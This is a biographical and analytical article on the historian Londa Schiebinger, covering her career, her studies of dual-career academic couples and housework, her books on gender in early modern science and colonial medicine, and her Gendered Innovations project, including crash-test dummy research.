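# Londa Schiebinger: historian of science and director of Gendered Innovations

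## Who is Londa Schiebinger, and how did she reach her chair at Stanford?

Londa Schiebinger (born 1952) is an American historian of science. She is the John L. Hinds Professor of History of Science at Stanford University and the founding director of Gendered Innovations, a project that brings questions about sex and gender into the design of scientific and engineering research. Most of her own books are about early modern Europe and its colonies. She appears in debates about AI because she and the computer scientist James Zou argued in *Nature* in 2018 that machine-learning systems take their patterns from records people made, including the old inequalities in those records. By then she had spent more than thirty years studying how a society's assumptions get into what it counts as knowledge.

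Historians of science study how people came to know, or believed they knew, things about nature. They ask, for example, who did the anatomy or botany of an earlier century, who paid for it, whom institutions admitted, and why some questions got attention while others did not. Stanford University's profile *Londa Schiebinger* divides her work into three strands: the part women played in the science of the past, the way gender is built into universities and academies, and "the gendering of human knowledge". The last refers to the claim that beliefs about men and women have shaped the content of science as well as who does it.

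*Sex*, in this literature, means biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. *Gender* means the cultural norms, roles and attitudes attached to being a woman, a man or gender-diverse. *Sex and gender analysis* means asking, at each stage of a study, whether either one could change the question, the data or the result. In a 2018 interview with the historians Claudia Opitz-Belakhal and Sophie Ruppel, *On gender, knowledge and scientific careers*, Schiebinger gave an example of why the two need separating. Jonathan Kane and Janet Mertz had looked at German medallists in the Mathematical Olympiad before 1989, and found girls among the East Germans but none among the West Germans. The two populations were presumably alike genetically, so Schiebinger looked to culture to explain the difference. The comparison is decent evidence that culture affects how many girls reach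 the top, but it cannot rule out a biological contribution, because it doesn't measure the effect of anything the two countries share.

*Intersectional analysis* is the study of how social categories such as gender, ethnicity, age and class act together. A firm that hires white women for its offices and Black men for its factory employs both women and Black people, so checking gender and ethnicity separately would not reveal that it excludes Black women.

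### Nebraska, Harvard and Penn State

Schiebinger earned a bachelor's degree in English at the University of Nebraska in 1974 and then, at Harvard, a master's in history in 1977 and a doctorate in 1984, working as a teaching fellow between the two. She went to Germany on a Fulbright grant in 1980–81 and to Paris on a smaller fellowship in the summer of 1982, according to *Londa Schiebinger*, her entry in Nebraska Authors, a database of the state's writers. At Harvard she chaired the organizing committee for a Women's History Week, and she founded the Boston-Area Colloquium for Feminist Theory with Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist who had turned to writing about gender and science. She also co-directed research for a television documentary about rural Northern Ireland, which Channel 4 broadcast in Britain in November 1984. Her dissertation was on women and the origins of modern science, and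 her first two books grew out of it.

Schiebinger lectured at Stanford from 1984 to 1986, in a program called Values, Technology, Science, and Society. She spent the following year in New York on a fellowship from the National Endowment for the Humanities, and worked in the history department of the University of Georgia in 1987–88. Her first professorship came in 1988, when Pennsylvania State University appointed her assistant professor of history and women's studies. It promoted her to associate professor in 1991 and full professor in 1993. She was away on a Guggenheim fellowship in 1991–92 and as a visiting associate professor at Princeton in 1992–93.

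At Penn State she was also founding director of the Women in the Sciences and Engineering Institute from 1994 to 1996, and in 1995 she helped start an inter-college program on science, medicine and technology in culture. She was a visiting professor in Göttingen that year, and a senior research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin in 1999–2000. From 2000 to 2004 she held Penn State's Edwin E. Sparks Professorship of the History of Science.

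Schiebinger returned to Stanford in 2004 to direct what is now the Michelle R. Clayman Institute for Gender Research. The university's list of her appointments gives no starting date for the Hinds chair, but she held it by 2008, when it appeared beside her name in an institute report on couple hiring. Penn State and Stanford had each hired her and her husband, the historian of science Robert Proctor, as a couple, she told Opitz-Belakhal and Ruppel.

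### Two studies at the Clayman Institute

The Clayman Institute was founded in 1974 and is one of the oldest American research organizations devoted to women and gender. Schiebinger directed it until 2010. She sorts equality policy into three "fixes": fixing the numbers of women, the institutions, and the knowledge. Gendered Innovations, which she launched in 2009, belongs to the knowledge fix. The institute's two best-known studies from her time as director concern institutions, particularly how universities had arranged academic careers around a professor with a wife at home.

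The larger study began with a faculty seminar in November 2005, followed by focus groups and pilot tests. Between November 2006 and January 2007, the institute sent an online questionnaire to nearly 30,000 full-time faculty at thirteen leading American research universities, five private and eight public, and 9,043 (30.4 percent) responded. The team also collected the universities' hiring policies and interviewed administrators and faculty at eighteen institutions. Schiebinger, Andrea Davies Henderson and Shannon Gilmartin reported the results in *Dual-Career Academic Couples* (2008).

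Thirty-six percent of the faculty surveyed had an academic partner, and another 36 percent had a partner employed outside academia. So 72 percent had a partner's work to consider when offered a job in another city. Ten percent had joined or stayed at their current university through a "dual hire", in which the university finds a post for both partners. Dual hires had grown from 3 percent of all hires in the 1970s to 13 percent since 2000. Of those who had successfully negotiated one, 88 percent said the first partner would have turned the job down if the second had not found suitable work.

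The case for treating this as a matter of gender equality rests on differences between the women's answers and the men's:

| Share of respondents | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have an academic partner | 40% | 34% |
| Belong to a dual hire | 13% | 7% |
| In academic couples: feel the partnership has cost them professional mobility | 54% | 41% |
| Scientists in academic couples: partner is also a scientist | 83% | 54% |
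| Full professors recruited first in a dual hire: partner has equal rank | 53% | 19% |

The women's most common reason for refusing an outside offer was that the other university had no suitable position for their academic partner. A physics department that ignores partners therefore makes it harder to recruit women. Many women scientists have partners who are also scientists, so the partner may well need a laboratory too. Among the 596 respondents from underrepresented minorities, the gap between the sexes nearly disappeared, with 30 percent of the women and 32 percent of the men having academic partners. A report on women faculty in general would have hidden this, which is the practical argument for intersectional analysis.

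Women made up 41 percent of respondents but on average only 31 percent of the faculty at these universities, and the team chose not to reweight the results. Reweighting would make little difference. The proportion with academic partners would stay at about 36 percent, and the proportion of dual hires would be about 9 percent. A bigger worry is that seven in ten of those invited never answered, and people with a partner to place had more reason to respond, though the invitation called it only "a new nationwide faculty survey". The report also opens by applying the 36 percent to all American professors, which is a stretch because the survey covered only thirteen elite universities.

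Schiebinger and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that the second partner in a dual hire is the weaker scholar. They compared career publication counts within broad fields. In the natural sciences, second hires had published slightly fewer articles (a correlation of −0.06), but they were also more often women and more often junior. Once the team controlled for gender and rank, the coefficient shrank to −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The social sciences showed the same pattern, and the humanities showed no significant gap. However, the natural-science test included only 39 second hires among some 1,460 people, and all of them had won full-time, tenure-line posts. The results are reasonable evidence that second hires are not much less productive, but the test could easily have missed a modest difference, and the team advised caution.

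The study's main recommendation was that universities adopt written, agreed rules for how a request for a partner's job should move between departments, not that they hire more couples. Practice at the time was improvised and often secret, and most respondents did not know whether their own university had a policy. Schiebinger put the case to administrators in terms of competition. "Faculty today are voting with their feet," she told Stanford News (2008). Thirteen years later, a task force at California State University, San Bernardino reviewed the policies, guides and reports of 27 universities and still called the study the most comprehensive on the topic (CSUSB, 2021).

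Schiebinger and Gilmartin used the same survey for a shorter article, *Housework Is an Academic Issue*, published in 2010 in *Academe*, the magazine of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). It covered only tenured and tenure-track natural scientists with a partner of the other sex, 910 men and 312 women. The women reported doing 54 percent of the cooking, shopping, laundry and cleaning in their homes, and the men reported 28 percent. Both sexes worked about 56 hours a week at their jobs, so the women were not offsetting the extra housework with shorter hours at work. Male assistant professors did 35 percent, more than male full professors but far less than their female peers, so the gap was not limited to the older generation.

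The article's most quotable figure, more than ten hours of housework a week for women and five for men, is an estimate. The survey asked for percentage shares, which Schiebinger and Gilmartin converted into hours using other research on how long such chores take. The shares are also self-reported, and people's partners would not always report the same ones.

They proposed that universities, which already subsidized health care, child care and sometimes housing or tuition, offer employees a flexible yearly sum that could also be spent on housework, provided the cleaners got competitive wages and benefits. In support, they noted that scientists who paid for help had published more, even after controlling for rank, gender, salary and the scientists' own share of the chores. This could be because paid help frees time for writing papers, or because people absorbed in their papers are quicker to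 pay for help.

Readers of the AAUP article raised other objections. One, a divorced junior professor with two children, wrote that she did all the housework and earned all the income, and that the analysis didn't cover her situation. She was right about the data, but the proposed benefit would have covered her, since nobody needed a partner or children to claim it. Another suspected that men and women have different standards of cleanliness, which the survey had no question to test. If they do, some of the women's extra housework is a matter of preference, and the figures overstate how much of it their partners impose on them.

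The article draws on Schiebinger's first book to connect its survey of laundry to her work as a historian. In that book, she had traced the separation of workplace from home in Western societies to about two hundred years ago and linked the exclusion of women from universities to that separation. She and Gilmartin argued that institutions can change an arrangement that began so recently.

### Honors

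Several of Schiebinger's prizes were for particular books, while others recognize her career. The earliest major one of these was the Guggenheim fellowship of 1991–92, which goes to scholars and artists based on their past work and a proposed project.

The Humboldt Research Award honors a researcher's whole record and pays for a stay in Germany. Biographical accounts date Schiebinger's award to either 1998 or 1999. According to the Humboldt Foundation's record, the award belongs to the 1998 program, but her stay with the historian Lorraine Daston at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin began on 1 June 1999. The University of La Laguna's *Laudatio*, a speech of praise for her, describes her as the first woman to receive the award, while other accounts describe her as the first woman historian to receive it. Neither claim is in the foundation's record or in Stanford's list of her honors. It is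 hard to believe that she was the first woman, since the prize had by then gone to researchers in all disciplines for a quarter of a century. The claim that she was the first woman historian is plausible but unconfirmed.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society and research center, elected Schiebinger in 2014. Its entry on her, *Londa L. Schiebinger*, gives her studies of gender in science, medicine and technology as the grounds and also mentions her advocacy of policy change.

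Four European universities have given her honorary doctorates. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel awarded the first in 2013. Lund University's Faculty of Science awarded another in 2017, which is unusual for a historian. At the University of Valencia, on 12 March 2018, the sociologist Capitolina Díaz (2018), in *Laudatio de Londa Schiebinger*, praised her for turning the tracking of sexism in science, past and present, into a workable research program. The University of La Laguna in Tenerife awarded the fourth, honoring her alongside the writer Ken Bugul, Amparo Moreno Sardà and the chemical engineer Nicholas Peppas. The ceremony took place on Saturday, 18 January 2025, according to the University of La Laguna's announcement of Peppas's degree, *Universidad de La Laguna Awards Prof. Nicholas A. Peppas*. Her sponsor there, the computer scientist Carina González González, emphasized Gendered Innovations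 and bias in machine learning.

Harvard's graduate school gave her its Centennial Medal on 27 May 2026, one of four that year. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Names 2026 Centennial Medalists* (2026), the medal is the school's highest honor and goes to alumni for contributions to society that grew out of their graduate studies. The citation, Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Londa Schiebinger* (2026), starts with her 1984 dissertation and the two books that came out of it, and gives her equal credit for Gendered Innovations, which she launched twenty-five years after the degree.

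## What did her books argue about women and science?

Schiebinger's first book, *The Mind Has No Sex?* (1989), opens with Marie Curie, who lost election to the Académie des Sciences in Paris by two votes shortly before winning her second Nobel Prize. The Institut de France, to which the academy belonged, voted 90 to 52 that it should never elect a woman, on the grounds that the tradition against doing so was "immutable". Schiebinger argues that people had disputed this tradition from the beginning. Not long after the Académie Française was founded in 1635, the critic Gilles Ménage proposed three women for membership. None was admitted, but the question was evidently open to debate.

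### Women in science before the academies

Universities had kept women out since the Middle Ages, with a few exceptions, mostly in Italy, such as Laura Bassi, who became professor of physics at Bologna in the 1730s. But much of the new science of the seventeenth century went on outside the universities, so Schiebinger looked at who was present there. At princely courts and in the salons of Paris, birth counted for more than learning, so a noblewoman outranked a scholar. In craft households, wives and daughters learned and practised the trade, and many German astronomers ran their observatories as family workshops. Science also had women readers. Caroline Humphrey, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, noted that the *Ladies' Diary*, an English periodical founded in 1704, announced in 1709 that it would drop its cookery articles because readers wanted more mathematics.

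By Schiebinger's count, women made up about 14 percent of German astronomers between 1650 and 1710. In a later essay for teachers, College Board's *Milestones for Women in Science*, she compared this with a modern figure of 6 percent. The comparison is shaky because the early figure includes children who helped in a family business, while the modern one presumably counts people with jobs. Her encyclopedia entry *Winkelmann, Maria Margaretha* names six women astronomers of the period, and three of them are Maria Winkelmann and her two daughters. Winkelmann married in 1692, so the daughters were teenagers at most when the period ended.

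Lorraine Daston, reviewing the book in *Science* in December 1989, had a related reservation. She thought the neglected cases were valuable as counterexamples, but said that neither salon nor workshop had produced "more than a handful of prominent women scientists". She agreed with Schiebinger that first the universities and then the academies were chiefly to blame. Both comments appear in *Schiebinger, Londa 1952-*, a reference-book profile that collects reviews. Her reservation weakens Schiebinger's argument only to a limited extent, because the academies turned away qualified women, Winkelmann being the best example, whether or not many women became famous.

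Winkelmann (1670–1720), a Lutheran minister's daughter, trained in the house of a self-taught peasant astronomer. There she met Gottfried Kirch, Germany's leading astronomer, who was some thirty years older. Marrying him gave her a career that she could not have had alone. When the new academy in Berlin made Kirch its astronomer in 1700, she worked as his assistant. In 1702 she discovered a comet while he slept. The report in the main scientific journal carried his name, though his notebooks show that the discovery was hers. She also helped prepare the academy's calendars. The academy had a monopoly on selling them and relied on it for part of its income.

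Kirch died in 1710 and Winkelmann petitioned to succeed him. She appealed to a guild principle that let a widow carry on the family business, and the academy's president, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, supported her. The officials refused, complaining that even in Kirch's lifetime people had ridiculed the academy because a woman prepared its calendar. They did not question her qualifications. In 1716 she returned to the academy's observatory as assistant to her son. The council reprimanded her the next year for taking too public a role there, and eventually forced her out. The academy elected no woman scientist until the physicist Lise Meitner in 1949.

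The officials gave their reason, so historians don't have to guess whether they refused Winkelmann because of her sex or her ability. Schiebinger also calls the refusal an important negative precedent for other women, but that is harder to establish from one petition. Winkelmann's claim came through her husband, and the custom she appealed to would have helped astronomers' widows rather than women in general.

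The same happened in medicine, where university-trained men took over childbirth during the eighteenth century. Medical colleges refused to admit midwives, who were left mainly with poor patients. According to Schiebinger, people in the early seventeenth century had known about two hundred methods of contraception and abortion, and much of that knowledge disappeared as midwives lost standing. Church and state wanted larger populations, so they had no reason to preserve it.

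### The skeleton dispute

Finally, Schiebinger explained how women's exclusion from science came to look natural. Political writers from John Locke to Jean-Jacques Rousseau had begun to base the state on natural rights. An appeal to natural rights, she told Opitz-Belakhal and Ruppel, "could be countered only by proof of natural inequalities", and anatomists looked for that proof in women's bones. Earlier anatomists had mostly confined sex differences to the reproductive organs.

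The drawing central to her account appeared in a French edition of Alexander Monro's textbook on bones, published in Paris in 1759. It shows a female skeleton with a very small skull, a narrow rib cage and a prominent pelvis. Schiebinger links it to Marie Thiroux d'Arconville, one of the few women then active in French science, but the attribution isn't certain. The edition carried the name of the anatomist Jean-Joseph Sue, and Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for *Skeleton of a woman*, a 1798 engraving after Sue, records only Schiebinger's view that the design may be d'Arconville's.

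The German anatomist Samuel Thomas von Soemmerring published a rival in 1797, *Tabula sceleti feminini juncta descriptione*. He chose the skeleton of a well-built woman of twenty, put someone else's skull on it, and compared the proportions with classical statues such as the Venus de' Medici. His female skeleton had a larger head relative to its body, which is correct, and a wider rib cage. The Scottish anatomist John Barclay objected that women's rib cages had to be smaller because women led restricted lives and breathed less vigorously. In his 1829 atlas, Barclay printed the 1759 female skeleton next to that of an ostrich, a bird with a long neck and a large pelvis, and the male skeleton next to that of a horse.

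Anatomists who took head size as a measure of intelligence had to explain why women's skulls were larger than men's in proportion to their bodies. They treated the large skull as a sign of incomplete growth, as in a child. This is the strongest part of Schiebinger's case. Anatomists still concluded that women were less intelligent when the measurement suggested the opposite, so their conclusion can't have depended on the measurement. The drawings are weaker evidence by themselves. As the physicist Athene Donald pointed out in Occam's Typewriter's *Skeletons and Unconscious Bias* (2011), the woman drawn in 1759 may have spent her life in a corset, in which case the artist could have drawn an unusual body accurately.

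Humphrey thought the book offered "incontrovertible evidence" of the part science played in creating Western ideas of gender. The historian Michael Stolberg disputed some of that evidence in *A woman down to her bones*, published in the journal *Isis* in 2003. He was also responding to Thomas Laqueur, who had argued that Europeans before the eighteenth century held a "one-sex model", in which the female body was an inferior version of the male. Stolberg found that leading physicians around 1600 already insisted that the female skeleton and genitals had unique and purposeful features, and illustrated them. Because Enlightenment ideals of equality played no role that early, he pointed instead to physicians' growing taste for personal discovery, the rise of gynecology as a specialty, and new ideas about marriage and motherhood among the upper-class families whose support physicians wanted.

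Schiebinger replied in the same issue with "Skelettestreit", or "skeleton quarrel". In the abstract indexed by PhilArchive, she wrote that Stolberg's broad movement consisted of only one female skeleton that Felix Platter published in 1583 and a copy that Caspar Bauhin printed in 1597. Stolberg admitted that such pictures had not become standard in textbooks, whereas distinctively female skeletons "flooded Europe after about 1730". Laqueur similarly replied that stray observations do not discredit a worldview. Bauhin also printed a female skeleton in his 1605 textbook, but this is weak evidence of a wider movement because he took most of that book's engravings from other people's work, according to the College of Physicians of Philadelphia's *Ossium & cartilaginum mulieris contextus*.

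Printers had published a female skeleton well over a century before the drawings Schiebinger made famous, so she was wrong to call these eighteenth-century drawings the first, as she still did in 2018. Her claim about when such drawings became common still holds. *Sex Estimation of the Human Skeleton*, a later textbook, also describes early pictures of female skeletons but little early interest in sex differences. It cites Schiebinger for the second point, however, so it isn't independent support. Both she and Stolberg think anatomy helped make women's place in the home look natural.

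Her explanation held up less well. If physicians were already describing purposeful differences between the sexes around 1600, the need to answer Enlightenment egalitarians may explain why the idea spread, but not where it came from. Even 1730 is too early for a response to the American and French revolutions, though not to Locke.

### Why Linnaeus chose "Mammalia"

In *Nature's Body* (1993), Schiebinger turned from the people who did science to what they wrote. Its best-known chapter is about the word "mammal." *Why Mammals Are Called Mammals* (Schiebinger 1993), the article version, begins by explaining why Linnaeus needed a new name for a group of animals, most of which naturalists since Aristotle had called quadrupeds. The English naturalist John Ray pointed out in 1693 that whales and manatees have the same kind of heart and lungs as quadrupeds but lack the four feet. In 1735 the Swedish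 naturalist Carl Linnaeus put human beings among the quadrupeds, to general outrage. His French rival, the Comte de Buffon, observed that humans have two feet and two hands, and apes four hands and no feet. In the tenth edition of his *Systema naturae* (1758), Linnaeus introduced *Mammalia*, from the Latin *mamma*, a breast or teat.

*Mammalia* was an odd choice. Linnaeus named none of his other five classes of animals for a reproductive organ. Only females produce milk, and only for a time, and he knew that stallions have no teats. Even whales have some hair, so he could have used *Pilosa* ("the hairy ones"), which Ray had already suggested. *Lactentia* ("the sucking ones") would have kept the reference to milk and covered both sexes, since males also suckle when young.

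Because Linnaeus had alternatives to the name *Mammalia*, Schiebinger infers that politics and culture influenced his choice. He was a physician with seven children, and in 1752 he had prepared a dissertation against wet nursing, the practice of paying another woman to breastfeed one's baby. In it he contrasted women who withheld their milk with whales, lionesses and tigresses, which nurse their young willingly. By the 1780s, parents in Paris and Lyon were sending up to 90 percent of infants to wet nurses, and many of the infants died. Schiebinger accepts that babies were safer with their mothers, but she objects that campaigners against wet nursing also told women that nature meant them for the home, at a time when men were claiming new rights as citizens. She also notes that Linnaeus introduced *Homo sapiens*, "man of wisdom", in the same volume as *Mammalia*, so that his terms linked humans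 to animals through a female trait and set them apart by reason, traditionally considered a male one.

The link to wet nursing rests on timing and resemblance. In an American public radio interview, *What's a Mammal?* (Boyce, 2006), Schiebinger said that Linnaeus's tract against wet nursing did not discuss the term "Mammalia", but that he wrote it at nearly the same time, "and therefore these things were on his mind". Her own article contains a competing explanation, which is that Linnaeus thought teats useful for classification twenty years before he attacked wet nursing. In 1732, he wrote that if he knew the teeth of every animal and the number and position of its udders, he might work out a natural arrangement of quadrupeds.

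In *Misunderstanding Mammalia*, a 2020 post to a dinosaur mailing list, the linguistically trained writer Ben Creisler denies that there is any riddle. He argues that the ending *-alia* could mean "having" in eighteenth-century scientific Latin, so the name meant animals distinguished by having teats, not "of the breast", as Schiebinger and many others translate it. He was criticizing a different book, but the point also applies to Schiebinger's. It still doesn't explain why Linnaeus preferred teats to hair, which had the same diagnostic value in his system. And Linnaeus defended the name by saying that every man born of woman must admit that his mother's milk had nourished him.

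Linnaeus evidently had a technical reason to look at teats. The campaign for breastfeeding may well have made the name Mammalia more attractive to him, but there is no proof that it decided his choice. Schiebinger's further claim, that the name reinforced the push to keep women at home, has weaker support, because the campaign was under way before 1758 and did not depend on what zoologists called the animals.

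Other chapters concern plants and race. Linnaeus defined plant classes by the stamens, the male parts, and the orders below them by the pistils, the female parts, which repeated the social ranking of men over women. Anatomists compared races chiefly by men's skulls but defined women by their sexual traits. The article on mammals won the History of Science Society's prize for work on women in science in 1994, and the book won the Ludwik Fleck Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science in 1995.

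### Has feminism changed science?

Linnaeus and Buffon were both men, yet Buffon ridiculed Linnaeus's use of the teat to classify animals. The *Mammalia* chapter of *Nature's Body* therefore can't show that the gender of scientists affects their science, as a reviewer for *Publishers Weekly* took the book to do. Schiebinger takes up whether it matters who does the research in her third book, *Has Feminism Changed Science?* (1999).

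The first part of the book is about numbers. It runs from Christine de Pizan, who praised women's inventions in 1405, to the degrees, posts and pay of American women scientists in the late twentieth century. In the second part, on the culture of science, Schiebinger argues that laboratories reward a competitiveness many women dislike, and that women also do most of the work at home. Hiring more women does not by itself change either. The third part examines the content of science field by field, which is the real test of the title's question. New findings could come from having more women in a field, from feminist criticism of its assumptions, or from political pressure on its funders.

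Primatology looks like the clearest success. The mostly male researchers who began studying savanna baboons in the 1950s concluded that male aggression and dominance were normal and necessary in primate societies. Women who joined the work in the 1970s reported that elderly females determined what the group did, and that a male's success with females depended more on his relationships with them than on his rank. By the time Schiebinger wrote, women were earning nearly 80 percent of doctorates in primatology. But women and feminist ideas entered the field at about the same time, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

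Sharon Begley and Thomas Hayden, who wrote about the same subject for *Newsday*, described how biologists had assumed that a dominant stallion fathered all the foals in his herd of mustangs, until DNA tests showed that other males had sired more than two-thirds of them. The "harem" metaphor, which feminists criticized, may explain why nobody had checked, but the DNA tests, rather than that criticism, settled the question.

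In medicine, change depended more on politics. Researchers had left women out of most medical studies, including drug trials, although American women take the majority of prescription and other drugs. Schiebinger concluded that having more women doctors was not enough to change this, and that women and men also had to lobby, for example over breast cancer. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, opened an office for women's health research in 1990 and began the Women's Health Initiative in 1991. By 2018 Schiebinger was giving more credit to women's entry into academic medicine. She cited a study she had done with Mathias Nielsen of some 1.5 million medical papers, which linked women's authorship to attention to sex and gender. That is a correlation, and women may just be more likely to choose subjects in which sex obviously matters.

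Joan Mason, a chemist turned historian who reviewed the book for *American Scientist* (2000), admitted that she had never seen what her feminist friends wanted from chemistry. "How was I to feminize the Periodic Table?" she asked. She thought Schiebinger's case was strongest in anthropology, archaeology and primatology, where the subjects are people or their near relatives, and said that women in physics were still fighting for a place. She also complained that Schiebinger "scampers quickly through some large questions", including how to define science. M. H. Chaplin was warmer in *Choice*, a review journal for librarians, and wrote that nobody had treated the subject so comprehensively. The reference profile lists awards up to 2005 but none for this book or for *The Mind Has No Sex?*.

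### Lost knowledge in the Caribbean

In *Plants and Empire* (2004), Schiebinger returned to the knowledge of contraception and abortion that had disappeared with the midwives. She used *agnotology*, the study of how culture and politics produce ignorance, which she developed with Robert Proctor. Historians of science usually explain how people came to know something. Agnotologists also ask what people failed to learn, and why. They assume that nobody can study everything and that money, institutions and prejudice affect what gets left out.

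Schiebinger's main example is the peacock flower, which the German artist and naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian called *flos pavonis*. Merian was one of the few European women of her time to travel overseas for science. In her 1705 book on the insects of Suriname, then a Dutch colony, she recorded that enslaved Indian and African women used the plant's seeds to end their pregnancies so that their children would not be slaves. Although this was in print and Europeans were eagerly bringing home colonial plants and remedies, knowledge of abortion-inducing plants did not circulate freely between the West Indies and Europe. Schiebinger attributes this to relations between the sexes on both sides of the Atlantic, which affected what collectors gathered and what they passed over.

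It is hard to prove why something did not happen. One could object that Europeans already had some two hundred methods of their own, by Schiebinger's earlier account, and little need for another. She would presumably answer that they were losing those too, for similar reasons. In the Centennial Medal citation, the Harvard historian Joyce Chaplin credits her with showing that ignorance is often "a deliberate suppression of knowledge". Schiebinger herself speaks more mildly of "trade winds of prevailing opinion" that kept the knowledge from reaching Europe, which could happen without anyone deliberately suppressing it. In 2005 the book won the American Historical Association's James A. Rawley Prize in Atlantic History and the French Colonial Historical Society's Alf Andrew Heggoy Prize. A related article, "Feminist History of Colonial Science", won the J. Worth Estes Prize of the American Association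 for the History of Medicine the same year.

*Secret Cures of Slaves* (2017) is about medical experiments in the British and French West Indies. Schiebinger found that in many instances doctors did not test treatments freely on enslaved people, even though plantations held large numbers of people who could not refuse. Enslaved people were valuable property, and the planters who employed the doctors wanted to protect their investment. She sets this restraint against the violence of slavery as a whole. She also traces the cures that Africans and Indigenous Americans contributed, which Europeans often tested and used. She told Opitz-Belakhal and Ruppel that the evidence is lopsided because enslaved people left no written accounts of their medicine, and most of their healers appear in European texts only as "a slave doctor" or "a Negro doctor". She therefore followed the routes of medicinal plants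 across the Atlantic for evidence of whose knowledge had gone into the remedies. The gap in the record also affects her finding about experiments, since historians know mainly of the ones that European doctors chose to write down.

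## What is Gendered Innovations, and what has it changed?

In Gendered Innovations, Schiebinger asks scientists who are still designing their studies to consider the questions she had asked about eighteenth-century anatomists and botanists. Feminist critics had usually examined research after it was done. In the 1980s and 1990s, Evelyn Fox Keller, Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding challenged the idea that scientific knowledge is objective, and Haraway and Harding complained that scientists ignored who sets research priorities and who benefits from them. In *Gendered innovations*, Schiebinger (2014) acknowledged that gender theory had transformed the humanities and social sciences but achieved little in the natural sciences and engineering. She wanted to offer scientists something they could use. People had "always been talking about gender bias", she said in Mètode's *Interview with Londa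 Schiebinger*, whereas scientists and engineers care about "what new things they can see".

One of her examples is research on the ovary. In 1990 Andrew Sinclair identified a gene on the Y chromosome that sets off the development of testes. Geneticists concentrated on that pathway and assumed that embryos without the gene formed ovaries by "default". Around 2010 they described genes that actively build the ovary, and found that one of them, FOXL2, keeps an adult ovary from turning into a testis. Schiebinger credits this discovery to gender analysis, because someone had to question the idea of a passive female to make it. Her analysis explains well why nobody had looked for these genes earlier, but it explains less well why somebody eventually did, because she doesn't show that the geneticists got their doubts from gender scholarship.

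Schiebinger argues that fixing the knowledge depends on fixing the numbers of women and the institutions, and vice versa. Andrew Szeri, a mechanical engineer at Berkeley, moved his laboratory from applied physics toward medical problems, including a gel that women could use against HIV without needing a partner's consent. The mathematics hardly changed, but many more women joined the lab. This was only one laboratory, and other engineers would have to try the same change before anyone could call it a way to recruit women.

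Schiebinger coined the term "Gendered Innovations" in 2005, the year of a large conference on the subject at Stanford. The European Commission joined the project in January 2011, two years after its launch, and the US National Science Foundation joined in January 2012. From 2018 to 2020 she directed the Commission's expert group for the policy review *Gendered Innovations 2*, published in 2020. Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, gave her its award for science and innovation management in 2022.

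### How the project makes a case study

For each case study, the project holds a workshop where specialists in the subject and gender scholars work out what the problem is and how to fix it. Google researchers attended one on machine translation, for instance. The published case sets out a problem, a method of sex or gender analysis, and a solution. The project had twelve methods and 25 cases by 2014, and some forty examples by 2026.

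The method "analyzing sex" has five steps. Researchers report the sex of their subjects, look for variation within each sex and overlap between them, record related factors such as age and ethnicity, report results by sex, and say so when they find no difference. The last step matters because a literature containing only differences would exaggerate how much the sexes differ.

Schiebinger illustrates the method with a Norwegian and Australian collaboration on stem cells from bone marrow. The team used both male and female mice but only female cells, without considering why. The male mice died, and the researchers did not know why. The deaths don't prove that the mismatch between the sex of the cells and the sex of the mice was the cause, but the team couldn't test this without male cells. Schiebinger recommends testing all four combinations of donor and recipient sex.

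More combinations mean more work, and cost is a common objection. Schiebinger replies that experiments on cells are the cheapest stage of developing a drug: "If you get the first step wrong, you have wasted millions of dollars." This is persuasive for a drug company, which would pay for the later failure, but a university laboratory on a fixed grant bears the extra cost while most of the savings go to others. Recording the sex of the cells costs almost nothing, yet Schiebinger cites a 2011 Mayo Clinic study which found that researchers mostly failed to record it.

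Medical research sometimes neglects men. Doctors long treated osteoporosis as a disease of older women and based its diagnosis on the bones of young white women. Men over 75 suffer about a third of hip fractures, and men die of them more often than women do. Researchers established a comparison group of young men in 1997, but in 2014 doctors were still applying the female cutoff to men, and it was unclear whether it suited them.

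### Crash-test dummies

The method "rethinking standards and reference models" involves checking whose body designers treat as normal. In car safety, it is that of a man 175 cm tall who weighs 78 kg, according to Gendered Innovations' *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies*. Engineers developed the first test dummies for the US Air Force in 1949, when the armed forces kept women out of major combat roles, and dummies for civilian cars kept the male model. Work began in 1966 on a female dummy, which was a scaled-down man representing a very small woman, 150 cm tall and 49 kg. The 1988 version wore a rubber jacket with breasts. An average woman differs from a scaled-down man in torso and hip shape, muscle and ligament strength, spinal alignment and weight distribution.

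The case study cites two estimates of women's greater risk of severe injury in car crashes. *Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) used American crash data from 1998 to 2008 and found that belted women drivers had 47 percent higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 28 to 70 percent). A 2019 University of Virginia study of frontal crashes put the figure at 73 percent, after controlling for age, height, body mass index, collision severity and the car's model year.

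Women also drive different cars from men and have different crashes. *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, took account of vehicle weight and height, safety ratings, airbags and the type of collision. All the gaps in injury risk between women and men shrank, and one vanished. The largest analysis is from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) combined crash data from 2000 to 2022 and, for frontal crashes, controlled for 21 factors besides sex. In the table, 1 means equal odds for women and men.

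| Study of frontal or comparable crashes | Injury | Women's odds relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Severe | 1.47 |
| University of Virginia | Serious or worse | 1.73 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian | Moderate or worse | 2.23 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian | Serious or worse, excluding arms and legs | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Craig and colleagues | Moderate or worse | 1.46 |
| Craig and colleagues | Serious or worse | 1.16 (not significant) |

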